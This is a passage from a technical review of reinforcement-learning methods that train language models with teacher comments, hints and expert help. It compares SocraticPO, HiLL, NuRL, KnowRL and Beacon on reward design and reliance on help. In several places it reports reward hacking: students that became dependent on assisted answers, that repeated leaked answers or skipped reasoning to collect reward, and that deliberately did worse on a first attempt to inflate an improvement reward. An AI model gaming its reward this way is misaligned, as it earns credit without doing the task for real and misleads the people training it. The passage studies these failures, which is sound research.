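A fixed factor lacks the first property. Suppose the student solves 95 of 100 problems alone and 4 of the other 5 after one comment. With a factor of 0.8, the average reward is 0.935, so a correct assisted answer has an advantage of −0.135 and training makes it less likely. SocraticPO would give the same answer a reward of 0.95, slightly above its average of 0.941.

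SocraticPO's rule also has a weakness when the student rarely succeeds alone. If the student solves no problem in the batch alone, $\mu_1$ is 0, every assisted answer earns 0, and the student learns nothing from the teacher. The strict ordering in the second property also fails, since all the advantages are equal. Liu and colleagues used batches of 32 questions with eight rollouts each, so all 256 first attempts would have to fail for this to happen. But even a student that succeeds alone 1% of the time earns only about a hundredth as much for an assisted answer as for an unassisted one, and this is the student that most needs a teacher. Their experiments could hardly test this case, because even guessing succeeds on a quarter of the multiple-choice questions.

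### What the lower payment changes in the update

The centred advantages make the rule look stricter than it is. Consider one conversation that already contains a teacher's comment. Let $q$ be the student's chance of answering correctly from there, $r$ the reward for doing so, $b$ the batch average, and $\delta$ a variable that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected update is

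$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r\,\delta - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid c)\big] = r\,\nabla_\theta q$$

The average $b$ drops out of the expected gradient because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the student's own answers, apart from a small correction because each attempt contributes to the average. The expected update therefore depends on the gap in reward between a right answer and a wrong one in the same situation. In the example, that gap is 0.6 after one comment, although the advantage of the right answer is only 0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the updates slightly. Compared with full reward, the rule then cuts the weight on second attempts by about a third and raises the weight on first attempts by about a tenth.

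This also changes how to interpret the third property. When nearly all assisted attempts succeed, the expected update is close to zero even with full reward, because few failures remain to learn from, so the rule mainly removes noise. With full reward, each of those successes has a clearly positive advantage, and every update strengthens whatever wording the student happened to sample.

Liu and colleagues state their objective as the total reward of a rollout, but their update credits each attempt only with its own reward. A failed first answer therefore gains nothing from a later success, whether that success earns 1 or 0.6, so the incentive to wait for help does not follow from the update equation. If the update did follow the stated objective, a smaller reward for assisted answers would also make waiting for help less attractive. When second attempts succeed 95% of the time, cutting their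 reward from 1 to 0.6 would raise the gain from solving a problem on the first attempt from 0.05 to 0.43.

The harm more plausibly comes from the updates on assisted conversations. In the example, 50 of the 150 attempts follow a comment, and with full reward each carries the same weight as an unassisted attempt. Liu and colleagues capped the size of the gradient and trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps the size of each step roughly constant. The more assisted conversations contribute to a step, therefore, the less first attempts contribute. Behaviour that suits a conversation with a tutor may also spread to conversations without one, since the same parameters produce both.

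### Results on science questions

Liu and colleagues used undergraduate-level reasoning tasks in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science from SciKnowEval, a collection of science questions. One task is to identify the molecule a synthesis started from, and another is to find the volume of a crystal's unit cell. The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters, and the teacher was either a copy of it or the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. Each rollout allowed two attempts, and so at most one comment. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four subjects.

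| Pay for an assisted answer | Qwen3-4B as teacher | Qwen3.5-27B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.7188 | 0.7057 |
| 0.8 | 0.7406 | 0.7259 |
| SocraticPO's rule | 0.7498 | 0.7624 |

Before training, the student scored 0.5478. Reinforce++, the policy-gradient method on which SocraticPO builds, raised this to 0.7388 without a teacher. GRPO reached 0.7320 and its variant GSPO reached 0.7262. When assisted answers earned full reward, training with a teacher did worse than training without one, by 2.0 points with the weaker teacher and 3.3 with the stronger. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that assisted successes can reduce how much unassisted skill a student gains. With SocraticPO's rule, training with the stronger teacher did 2.4 points better than training without a teacher.

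The student learned more from the stronger teacher than from a copy of itself only under SocraticPO's rule. When assisted answers received full reward or 0.8 of it, the student learned more from the copy. This fits the explanation that some updates are wasted, because a better teacher produces more assisted successes and so more reward in conversations that will not occur after training.

Another ablation suggests the same. Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher's comments with a fixed request to try again, and accuracy fell to 0.7064, below training with no second attempt at all. The student had no clue to wait for, and only the teacher's guidance had changed, so the lower reward for second attempts should still have applied. The student could still gain by ruling out its first choice. Even so, practice at second attempts seems to have made first attempts worse. An experiment that kept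 the teacher but left second attempts out of the update would better distinguish the explanations.

In the training curves with reward decay, accuracy after guidance rises first and unassisted accuracy follows. With full reward for assisted answers, accuracy after guidance rises faster early on, but most of the later gain in unassisted accuracy is missing. Liu and colleagues attribute the two stages to decay gradually reducing the advantage of guided answers. The centred advantage does shrink as guided attempts succeed more often, but the reward itself grows as the student improves, so the rule is strictest at the start of training. When a student goes from solving 30% of a batch alone to solving 70%, the reward for an assisted answer rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

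#### How firm the numbers are

The test sets are small: 210 questions in chemistry, 80 in physics, 50 in biology and 94 in materials science. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from having few questions. They report no repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary with a different random seed.

The reported results give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. On materials questions the untrained student already scored 0.74, so SocraticPO's rule must have given assisted answers a reward close to 0.8 from early on, much like the fixed factor. But the two rules ended 1.9 points apart with the stronger teacher and 2.5 with the weaker one. Differences of about two points, including the gain over Reinforce++, therefore deserve some caution. The 5.7-point gap between SocraticPO's rule and full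 reward with the stronger teacher is harder to attribute to chance, and it has the same sign in all four subjects.

Biology accounts for much of the average gap between the rule and full reward. The gap was 10.9 points there, or between five and six questions, against 7.3 in chemistry, 3.0 in physics and 1.5 in materials science. Weighting questions equally, instead of subjects, shrinks SocraticPO's lead over the self-distillation method SDPO from 2.6 points to 0.9. It is unclear what the student learned in biology. In the sample question, the student is given a protein sequence with four mutations and must state the mutant's fitness, a measured quantity that step-by-step reasoning can hardly determine. A student could improve on such questions by learning which values are common.

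All these figures come from one student model and one family of multiple-choice questions. The experiments also did not test how the rule ranks two rounds of help against one.

#### Showing the teacher the answer

Liu and colleagues also gave the teacher the correct answer, which lowered the student's accuracy in most cases. They suggest that a teacher that knows the answer may reveal it despite instructions, and may work backwards from it instead of finding the student's mistake. Access to the answer appeared to help in one case, where an eight-billion-parameter model guided itself in chemistry.

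Reward decay does not protect against leaked answers. It lowers the reward based on the number of comments, regardless of their content. For the same number of comments, an answer the student copied from a careless comment therefore gets the same reward as one it reached by correcting its own error. To check whether the student was just learning to imitate its teacher, the researchers tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models on materials questions, using an eight-billion-parameter teacher. The divergence did not fall consistently, which suggests that imitation was not the main source of the improvement.

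### Full pay elsewhere, and moving the lesson to the unassisted prompt

Giving full reward for assisted answers has done less damage in other experiments. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with critiques from a much larger model. The student had two attempts in training, with no reduction in reward for the second, and only one in testing. They compared this student with the same model trained by GRPO on single attempts.

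| Task | One attempt, no teacher | Two attempts, critique, full pay |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.373 | 0.352 |
| Shortest Path | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.125 | 0.950 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 0.526 | 0.523 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 0.558 | 0.578 |

On most tasks, the critiques made almost no difference to unassisted accuracy. Accuracy with critiques reportedly rose, so this is still assisted reward hacking in the wide sense, but it is milder than the loss on SciKnowEval.

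Binary Matrix is an exception. The untrained student solved 0.1% of those puzzles, and training with critiques and full reward for assisted answers raised that to 95%. SocraticPO's rule would at first have given an assisted answer about a thousandth of the reward for an unassisted one, which might have prevented most of this gain. A single rule for every task looks hard to justify when full reward for assisted answers can harm training on one task and help this much on another.

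Song, Chen and colleagues propose to keep the assisted answer and change the context in which the student learns it. Training takes the corrected second answer and makes it more likely as a reply to the original problem, with the failed attempt and the critique removed. To get an unbiased gradient of unassisted success this way, one weights each answer $y$ by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid \text{problem})}{\pi_\theta(y\mid \text{problem, first attempt, critique})}$$

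This ratio is $e^{-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the answer's reliance on help, measured as Xia and colleagues measure hint reliance. In principle, it is the right weight for an assisted success because it gives almost full credit to an answer the student might have given anyway and very little to one that depended on the critique. But the ratio varied so much over long answers that training became unstable. Song, Chen and colleagues had better results when they dropped it and accepted a biased gradient, with unassisted accuracy reaching 0.802 on Knights and Knaves and 0.830 on Shortest Path. A second method, which trains the student to predict the critique as well as to earn reward, reached 0.880 and 0.905.

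If every assisted attempt succeeds and the baseline is the average of the assisted rewards, all advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues count this as a benefit for SocraticPO, because the lost updates would have strengthened behaviour in assisted conversations. Song, Chen and colleagues treat it as a defect, because their method carries the corrected answers back to the original problem and would learn nothing from them just when the teacher is most effective. They therefore compare each second attempt with the average of the first attempts, so the signal persists until the student can succeed alone.

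SDPO, one of the comparison methods in the SciKnowEval experiments, takes a similar approach with token-level supervision. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the method. The student processes its attempt again with feedback in its context, and training moves its token probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback. SDPO averaged 0.7367 on SciKnowEval, about the same as Reinforce++, but had the highest chemistry score of any method, 0.7961.

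### Discounts on later success

Some reward rules do create the incentive that SocraticPO's update avoids. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) studies a reward for two attempts with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma\, r_1$$

With $\gamma = 0$, a program that is right both times earns 0, and one that is wrong and then right earns 1. Training under this rule often lowered the first score, since that was a way to increase the improvement. At $\gamma=1$ only the second score counts, and the model did not learn to correct itself. At $\gamma=2$ the reward is the sum of both scores, which made training unstable. A student can learn to fail first even without a teacher's comments, as long as failing early raises the reward for the whole exchange.

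In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a three-billion-parameter student up to five attempts at each mathematics problem, with a request to try again as the only feedback. They compared a constant reward with one that falls by 0.2 per attempt and one that halves each time. Their training passes the final reward back undiminished to all earlier attempts, so without a discount, a failed first answer followed by a success earns as much as a correct first answer. Under halving, it earns half as much.

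The three schedules led to similar success rates within the allowed attempts, and halving reduced the number of actions by roughly 10%. The comparison did not show that a discount improves first answers, although Liu, Wang and colleagues found that training with several attempts raised first-attempt success compared with training on single attempts. In SocraticPO, by contrast, a fixed retry prompt lowered accuracy. The two experiments differ in student, subject, algorithm and credit assignment, any of which could explain the different results.

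*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer on any attempt, with no discount for later attempts, so that the model can explore freely in its early ones. The number of attempts allowed during training is random, from one to a maximum such as five. A model that knows it has several attempts loses little by trying an unlikely idea first. This approach makes sense when users also allow several attempts, but it doesn't help when the model can answer only once.

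*Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics chips), shows the same conflict with feedback that remains available after training. It first tried rewarding each attempt for its own result, as SocraticPO does, but this gave no credit to weak early versions that led to fast programs later. Rewarding every attempt for the best result in the sequence ignored each attempt's contribution. The chosen method rewards an attempt with its own score plus the discounted scores of later attempts. A discount factor of 0.4 produced weaker first attempts than the alternatives, but the most improvement as the number of attempts grew.

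Discounting also penalises a useful step as much as an idle one. *ProCredit* (2026), a study of software agents, proves that an extra turn reduces the credit of earlier turns by a share $1-\gamma$, or 5% at $\gamma=0.95$, whether the turn is useful or changes nothing. Agents trained with this discount took fewer turns. Their success barely changed on easy tasks, which needed few turns, but fell on medium and hard ones. A discount on assisted answers could have a similar effect if hard problems can only be solved through several rounds of correction.

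### Charges for asking

In SocraticPO, the teacher steps in after every failure, whether or not the student asks for help. Other systems let the student ask but penalize it for doing so. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) describes an early version, in which a student that answers questions in dialogue receives a penalty for each question it asks its teacher. The penalty represents the teacher's limited patience.

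*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) charges a fixed amount $r$ per request and pays 1 for final success, with $r$ set so that the total number of requests stays within a budget. If only one request is possible, asking is worthwhile when

$$p_{\text{help}} - p_{\text{no help}} > r$$

This inequality explains why a fixed penalty for using help does not by itself make the student independent. If the student solves a problem 70% of the time alone and 80% with help, a penalty of 0.2 stops it from asking. If it never solves the problem alone but solves it 80% of the time with help, asking still earns much more reward than not asking, even after the same penalty. The student therefore keeps relying on help for the hardest problems, unless something else in training teaches it to solve them.

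Learning when to ask for help is the intended result for systems that will keep their advisor. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) trains a small controller to decide when a cheap model should consult a stronger one. Neither model is trained, so success without the advisor cannot improve. On a set of software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the cheap model succeeded 18% of the time, the strong one 62%, and the pair 48% at less than half the strong model's cost.

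Their reasons for a flat charge also led them to apply no time discount. The controller incurs the charge when it asks but receives the reward for success only at the end. With a discount of 0.95 per step, success twenty steps later would count for only 0.36 of its value, while the charge would count in full. Early advice would then seem not worth the charge, and the controller would learn to ask late.

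*ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a small model to call larger ones, with a reward that combines success, efficiency and the user's preferences among tools. Building on its approach to cost, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, use the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1-\lambda \hat C)$$

where $\hat C$ is the cost of the attempt, including both the student's own computation and its queries, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Only correct answers pay it. If wrong answers paid too, a cheap failure would earn more than an expensive one, and training could favour failing cheaply. The flat charges described above do apply to failures, which discourages requests on problems that help would not solve. Under the rule of Lee and colleagues, asking on such a problem costs the student nothing.

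This rule can also make a correct answer less likely, which SocraticPO's cannot. Suppose that six of eight attempts at a problem succeed without a penalty and earn 1, one succeeds after a penalized query and earns 0.7, and one fails and earns 0. The average is 0.8375, so the correct answer with the query has an advantage of about −0.14. This is useful if the aim is to discourage unnecessary help, since the other attempts show that the student didn't need it. If most of the group fails, the same assisted answer has a large positive advantage. The penalty's effect therefore depends on how the student does on the individual problem, whereas SocraticPO's discount depends on how the student does across the whole batch.

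With the stronger models still available, the trained four-billion-parameter model solved 46.0% of a set of hard problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 21.2% for the original model. The penalty for using help made the model more economical with it, but reinforcement learning did not end its reliance on the stronger models. It kept asking for help later into its attempts than the version trained only on examples, and it learned to make repeated queries that carried small penalties.

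*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets the student ask experts for help during training but tests it alone. The paper describes a penalty for asking, but the reward it defines contains only a score for the answer and a small bonus for correct format. Help becomes scarcer because an expert's reply reaches the student with probability $1/s$ at training step $s$, so one request in ten succeeds at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. The number of turns allowed also shrinks.

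A seven-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 64.1% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 59.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the experts were copies of the student, the average was 58.9%, so the benefit depended on experts that differed from the student. In SocraticPO, a copy of the student did help, perhaps because the teacher there starts with the information that the first answer was wrong, which the student lacks.

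Song, Ma and colleagues also varied the schedule of expert access. A constant 2% chance of receiving a reply, chosen to provide the same total help, gave 59.7%, hardly better than no experts. Access that fell as $1/\sqrt{s}$ gave 62.8%, and access that fell as $1/s^2$ gave 59.8%. Help early in training helped much more than the same amount spread evenly, but removing it too fast lost nearly all the benefit. They did not test unlimited access throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how much unassisted skill the student would have lost if the experts had stayed.

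## Experiments on choosing and withdrawing hints

Reward decay leaves the help unchanged and lowers the student's reward for using it. A training method can also change the hints themselves, by looking for hints that the student will depend on less, giving hints less often, or withdrawing them as training goes on.

To show that training has made a student reliant on hints, researchers need to measure its accuracy with and without them, both before and after training, and check whether the gap grew. Few studies do this. Most report only accuracy without hints, which shows whether a method worked but not whether it worked by reducing reliance.

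### A model that learns to write hints

In April 2026 Xia and colleagues introduced HiLL, short for hint learning, which trains a hint writer alongside the student. The hint writer starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. The student makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and if all eight fail, the hint writer receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution. It writes four candidate hints, and the student makes eight new attempts with each. The attempts made with the best hint replace the failed group in the student's update. The four hints form their own group, which GRPO uses to train the hint writer.

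A valid hint earns the reward

$$R = \big(1-\hat p_h^{\,8}-(1-\hat p_h)^8\big)\; e^{-\max(\hat\rho_c,\,0)/T}$$

where $\hat p_h$ is the share of hinted attempts that succeed, $\hat\rho_c$ is hint reliance per token, and $T$ is 0.3. The first factor is the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures. The second, the transfer weight, takes its form from the transfer bound and falls as reliance rises. A hint earns −0.2 if it leaks the answer or a key computation, breaks the required format or makes the prompt too long.

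One problem shows what the transfer weight does. A segment AB of length 1 slides along the x-axis. One line joins the point P(0, 1) to A and another joins Q(1, 2) to B, and the student has to find the curve that their intersection traces. HiLL's 18-word hint suggested writing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating it. A hint writer trained without the transfer weight produced a 108-word hint that set A = (a, 0) and B = (a + 1, 0), then told the student to write the equations of both lines and solve for their intersection. The longer hint completes the key step, turning the geometry into algebra, and leaves the student a routine calculation. Three attempts in eight succeeded with the long hint and one in eight with the short one.

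The first factor of the reward is therefore 0.98 for the long hint and 0.66 for the short one. The two hints came from separate training runs. If both had been scored with the full reward, the short one would have scored higher only if its reliance was at least 0.12 lower per token, or 60 lower over a 500-token solution. Over the whole of training, the weight did make hints shorter and reduce the number of mathematical expressions in them.

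In a second, less reassuring example, the student has to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. Xia and colleagues present HiLL's hint as conceptual guidance, but it refers to a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and to "a result just above 25". The 12 is an intermediate value (33 − 21), and the correct answer is exactly 25. The hint writer's instructions forbid specific numerical values, so this hint broke them and nearly gave away the answer.

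The transfer weight offers little protection against such leaks. Suppose a hint makes the final number 1,000 times as likely and leaves the rest of a 1,000-token solution unchanged. Total reliance is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, but reliance per token is 0.007, so the hint keeps about 98% of its reward. Protection therefore depends on the separate check for leaked answers.

### What HiLL's results show

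The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems. All tests were without hints.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Self-written hints | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Xia and colleagues took the figures for GRPO and for self-written hints from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* instead of rerunning those methods, though they used the same 15,000 training problems and built on the same code. They evaluated their own students every 50 steps over 500 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest benchmark accuracy. Picking the best of ten noisy measurements overstates a score, especially for a method whose results fluctuate a lot.

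The comparison between the last two rows is fairer, because both versions went through the same procedure in the same study. The weight added 0.9 points on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen. All six scores rose on Qwen, but one fell on Llama, from 2.3 to 1.7 on the 2025 AIME competition. Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a gain of one point could partly be luck.

HiLL also tracked reliance during training. Reliance climbed steadily without the weight and stayed low with it. This shows that the reward controls reliance as intended, but reliance depends on the hint as well as the student. The rise could mean that the hints became more explicit, that the student came to depend on them more, or both. Testing the trained students on a common set of hints would have separated these possibilities. HiLL links lower reliance during training to higher accuracy afterwards but doesn't show that one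 caused the other, because the weight also changed the length and content of the hints.

The method slows training. A training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, where fewer groups failed completely, so fewer needed hints. With self-written hints, a step on Qwen took 2.3 times as long. Since the students trained for a fixed number of steps, the table doesn't show what GRPO could have achieved with the same computing time, for example by making more attempts at each hard problem.

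A later paper, *Teach to Learn* (2026), reran HiLL on a smaller, one-billion-parameter Llama model. HiLL averaged 5.7% over nine sets of problems, compared with 5.4% for GRPO and 6.1% for QuestA, which puts the first half of a solution in the prompt. These differences are too small to rank the methods, and they provide no evidence that a trained hint writer beats a hint that takes much less compute to produce.

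### How much a hint should give away

HiLL uses the reward to discourage hints that give a lot away. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead compared four fixed kinds of hint. An abstract cue names the knowledge a problem requires, partial steps give the first quarter of a solution, an explanation justifies the correct answer, and the most revealing hint states the answer and asks the student to reason for itself. The more a hint gave away, the less accurate the student was afterwards without hints. Students that had seen the answer learned to repeat it for the reward.

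*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this shortcut in a model that received the complete hint. The model at first wrote extremely short outputs and still earned high reward. The length of its outputs showed that it had skipped the reasoning, which reward alone would not have revealed.

Chen and colleagues found that explanations tended to reveal the answer in passing, for example with a remark that a method must be wrong because it gives a different result. They therefore have the student turn its own explanation into a general cue before training starts.

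Even abstract cues lowered accuracy when the student did not need them. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's unassisted accuracy on MATH 500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| When the student received hints | MATH 500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | 56.92 | 27.98 |
| From the start, on every problem | 53.41 | 24.84 |
| From the start, only if all attempts failed | 56.06 | 27.63 |
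| After GRPO stopped improving, on every problem | 53.09 | 26.62 |
| After GRPO stopped improving, only if all attempts failed | 58.04 | 28.28 |

The last two rows differ only in which problems came with hints, and their MATH 500 scores differ by five points. Giving hints on every problem also left the student almost four points below GRPO. This is fairly direct evidence that unnecessary help can reduce what a student learns to do alone. It does not establish reliance, because Chen and colleagues did not test the trained students with hints.

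The method, called NuRL, includes the hint in only seven of the eight new attempts. If those seven succeed and the unhinted one fails, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has an advantage of +0.38. The student therefore also gets a strong signal on the original problem, but that signal only discourages a wrong answer and gives no information about how to find the right one.

NuRL scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than GRPO, averaged over six benchmarks, on three models when the student wrote its own cues. Cues from GPT-o4-mini, a stronger model, raised the gain to as much as 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues also report that NuRL extends the range of problems a student can solve. With the stronger model's cues, the student answered 95.2% of GPQA questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, against 63.4% after GRPO. But GPQA questions have four options, so a student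 guessing at random would almost certainly choose the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 28.0% to 28.4%, so the student's guesses may just have become more varied.

#### The smallest hint that works

In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for hints that give the least information that suffices. They used DeepSeek-R1 to solve each problem and extract the principles the solution needs, such as a theorem. DeepSeek-R1 then checked these knowledge points for leaks, and the researchers rewrote any that failed. This left an average of 5.9 points per training problem. To shorten the list, they measured how often the untrained student solved a problem with all the points, with none, and with each one removed in turn. They dropped the points whose removal helped most and searched combinations of the other doubtful ones.

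The selection kept about 3.6 hint points per problem. The untrained student solved 22.4% of the training problems without help, 26.9% with every point and 33.5% with only the selected points, so the extra hints evidently lowered accuracy. The search has to consider combinations because the points interact. When removing each of several points individually improved accuracy, removing them all together did worse than the single removals in roughly 40% to 60% of cases.

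A short hint does not necessarily have low reliance. Yu and colleagues gradually lengthened hints and found that accuracy usually stayed flat, then jumped when a particular segment was added. A hint cut down to that segment is short, but it supplies exactly the step that the student could not find. They also choose hints for the highest accuracy with the hint present, whereas HiLL's transfer weight depends on whether the student could have written the solution without it.

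They also didn't train a student on the full lists of points, so the experiments don't show that smaller hints transfer better. They only compared training under two selection rules that kept almost the same number of points. After 900 steps, the student trained with the better rule scored 0.7 points higher on average.

Yu and colleagues did, however, test the student both with and without hints, before and after training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

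| Problems | Training | No hints | Selected hints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Before | 22.4 | 33.5 | 11.1 |
| Training set | After | 64.3 | 77.0 | 12.7 |
| Eight benchmarks | Before | 60.5 | 63.6 | 3.2 |
| Eight benchmarks | After | 70.1 | 74.2 | 4.1 |

On the training set, the student's accuracy rose by 42 points without hints and 44 points with them. Hints remained useful, but the student did not become much more dependent on them, which is good evidence against severe assisted reward hacking in this case. Easy problems came without hints during training, so the student also practised under test conditions. It is less certain how much the hints contributed, because JustRL, a simple training recipe for a model of the same size, reached 68.6% on the benchmarks.

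Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, also tested trained students with and without hints, using QuestA's much longer hints. On problems from the training data, removing the hint lowered pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, by 27.34% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 10.83% for one with four billion. They conclude that the students used the hint as a crutch. But half a solution would also help an untrained model, so without the same comparison before training, nobody can tell how much of the drop training caused. In KnowRL, most of the difference between results with and without hints already existed before training.

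### Fading hints during training

If hints help most early and harm most late, it makes sense to withdraw them gradually. Fan, Li and colleagues (*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, 2026) tried this on mathematics problems in many languages, where a model has to reason in the language of the question. They first ran a pilot in which Qwen2.5-7B always had part of a worked solution in its prompt. It earned more reward in training than the same model under plain GRPO but did worse in the test, the pattern that defines assisted reward hacking. Its answers also became longer, mostly because it repeated itself.

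Their method, LANG, starts with a complete worked solution in the prompt and keeps a shrinking share of it:

$$p_t = \tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the step at which hints end. The hint contains 85% of the solution a quarter of the way to $T$, 50% halfway and 15% at three quarters. Some languages lose their hints before $T$, because LANG sorts languages into three groups by how much text exists in them and stops giving hints to a group once enough of its problems have an attempt with a positive advantage.

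While hints are in use, this stopping rule is based on hinted attempts, so a generous hint can make a language look ready when the student still can't manage without hints. A few unhinted attempts at each stage would be a better guide.

On MMATH, a multilingual benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B trained with LANG gave a correct answer in the right language 28.6% of the time, compared with 26.3% for GRPO with a reward for keeping to the language. Fan and colleagues also ran a more informative ablation, in which they kept the full hints throughout training. Performance dropped, and since the rest of the training was the same, fading itself seems to have helped. The cosine schedule also did better than a linear or an exponential one. These comparisons use only accuracy without hints, so they isolate the effect of withdrawing help but do not measure how reliant either student had become on it.

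A schedule can also make hints rarer instead of shorter. Zhang and colleagues describe CBRL, a method that puts solved examples of related problems in the prompt and lowers the probability of doing so to zero over training. When the probability is one half, half of the prompts already have no examples, as at test time. Under LANG's schedule, which shortens hints, the student sees the problem without a hint only at the end of training. If the student was relying on one decisive line of the solution, its success rate may collapse when that line is removed.

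*Teach to Learn* fades the influence of hinted attempts on the update and leaves the hints in place. Its method, HATCH, multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by a weight based on

$$\frac{\text{share of problems with no unhinted success}}{\text{share with no unhinted success} + \text{share with mixed results}}$$

If 60% of problems have no unhinted success and 20% have mixed results, this fraction is 0.75. Once the shares change to 20% and 50%, it falls to 0.29. Unlike LANG's stopping rule, this rule depends on what the student can do alone.

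An experiment with Qwen3-8B motivated the weight. When each failed problem came with several hints, accuracy without hints rose faster at first than it did with a single hint, but it later declined, while accuracy with a single hint in training kept rising. This decline would be expected if hinted attempts gradually crowd out the rest of the update.

*Teach to Learn* also measured the angle between the gradients from hinted and unhinted attempts, which is close to the quantity a theory of transfer would need. Over the first 50 steps, the two gradients were often nearly at right angles, so a step that improved hinted performance would do little to improve unhinted performance. This fits the theory, but any two noisy gradients in a model with billions of parameters tend to be nearly at right angles. Measuring the angle between gradients from two separate batches of unhinted attempts would show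 how much of the result is noise. HATCH as a whole beat the best competing method by 1.0 to 4.3 points on three models. However, it also trains the student to write its own hints, so these gains don't isolate the effect of fading the hints.

### Removing the hint from the update

HiLL and the method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* leave the hint in the prompt when they compute the update, so any benefit for the original problem is indirect. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deletes the hint before the update, so training makes the successful text more likely as a response to the original problem.

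The student answers questions about images and can write short programs to crop, enlarge or measure them. When all eight of its attempts at a question fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro attempts the question. If Gemini's answer is correct, Gemini condenses its solution into a list of steps that leaves out the answer. The student then makes eight more attempts with this list in its prompt.

The difficulty is that one policy wrote the text and training updates another. The student produced each token with the hint $h$ in view, but the update concerns the probability of that token without it. The policy gradient assumes that these are the same policy. Beacon corrects for the difference by weighting each token with the ratio

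$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, h, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the student as it was when it wrote the text. Ordinary GRPO uses the same kind of ratio with the same prompt above and below the line, so it starts at 1 and drifts only as the student changes. In Beacon it starts elsewhere. If the hint made a token ten times as likely, the ratio starts at 0.1. Multiplied over a whole attempt, the starting ratios come to the same weight, $e^{-\rho}$, that made training unstable for Song, Chen and colleagues.

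GRPO also clips the ratio, which removes a token's gradient once the ratio has moved too far in the direction the update pushes it. Beacon clips at 0.8 and 1.2. In a successful attempt, the token with a ratio of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its normal weight. In a failed attempt, the same token has no effect, because its ratio is already below 0.8 and the update would lower it further. The student therefore learns least from the words that depended most on the hint. This keeps training stable, but those words may contain the idea the student was missing.

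In the two-step example, the student picks the right strategy 1% of the time without the hint and always with it. Half of the hinted attempts succeed, with advantages of +1 for successes and −1 for failures. Every hinted attempt uses the right strategy, so comparing these attempts only with one another cannot show the strategy's value, and without clipping the pushes from successes and failures would cancel. Clipping removes the push from the failures and leaves 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.005, from the successes, which is as weak as the push toward the strategy in training without a hint. Song, Chen and colleagues avoid the cancellation by comparing assisted attempts with unassisted ones. Real hints usually change the probabilities of many tokens by smaller factors, so Beacon's correction suits them better than this extreme case.

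Wang and colleagues report accuracy averaged over 13 benchmarks. GRPO without hints reached 57.10%, and adding the hinted attempts raised this to 57.62%. With a further reward for using tools only when necessary, the hinted attempts raised accuracy more, from 57.75% to 58.98%. This ablation adds or removes the whole hint procedure and includes no version that keeps the hint in the update, so it can't show that the gains came from deleting the hint. It also doesn't measure reliance on hints.

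Le and colleagues do the opposite and preserve some of the hints' effect. They train a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity at one layer, to make the responses written with hints more likely when the prompt contains only the original problem. The vector stays in place after training, when no hints are available. On average, it raised pass@8 by 2.60% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.21% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Because the same vector is used for every problem, it can't contain the solution to any of them, but it may carry over general habits that the hints encouraged.

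## Experiments with teacher-written parts of a solution

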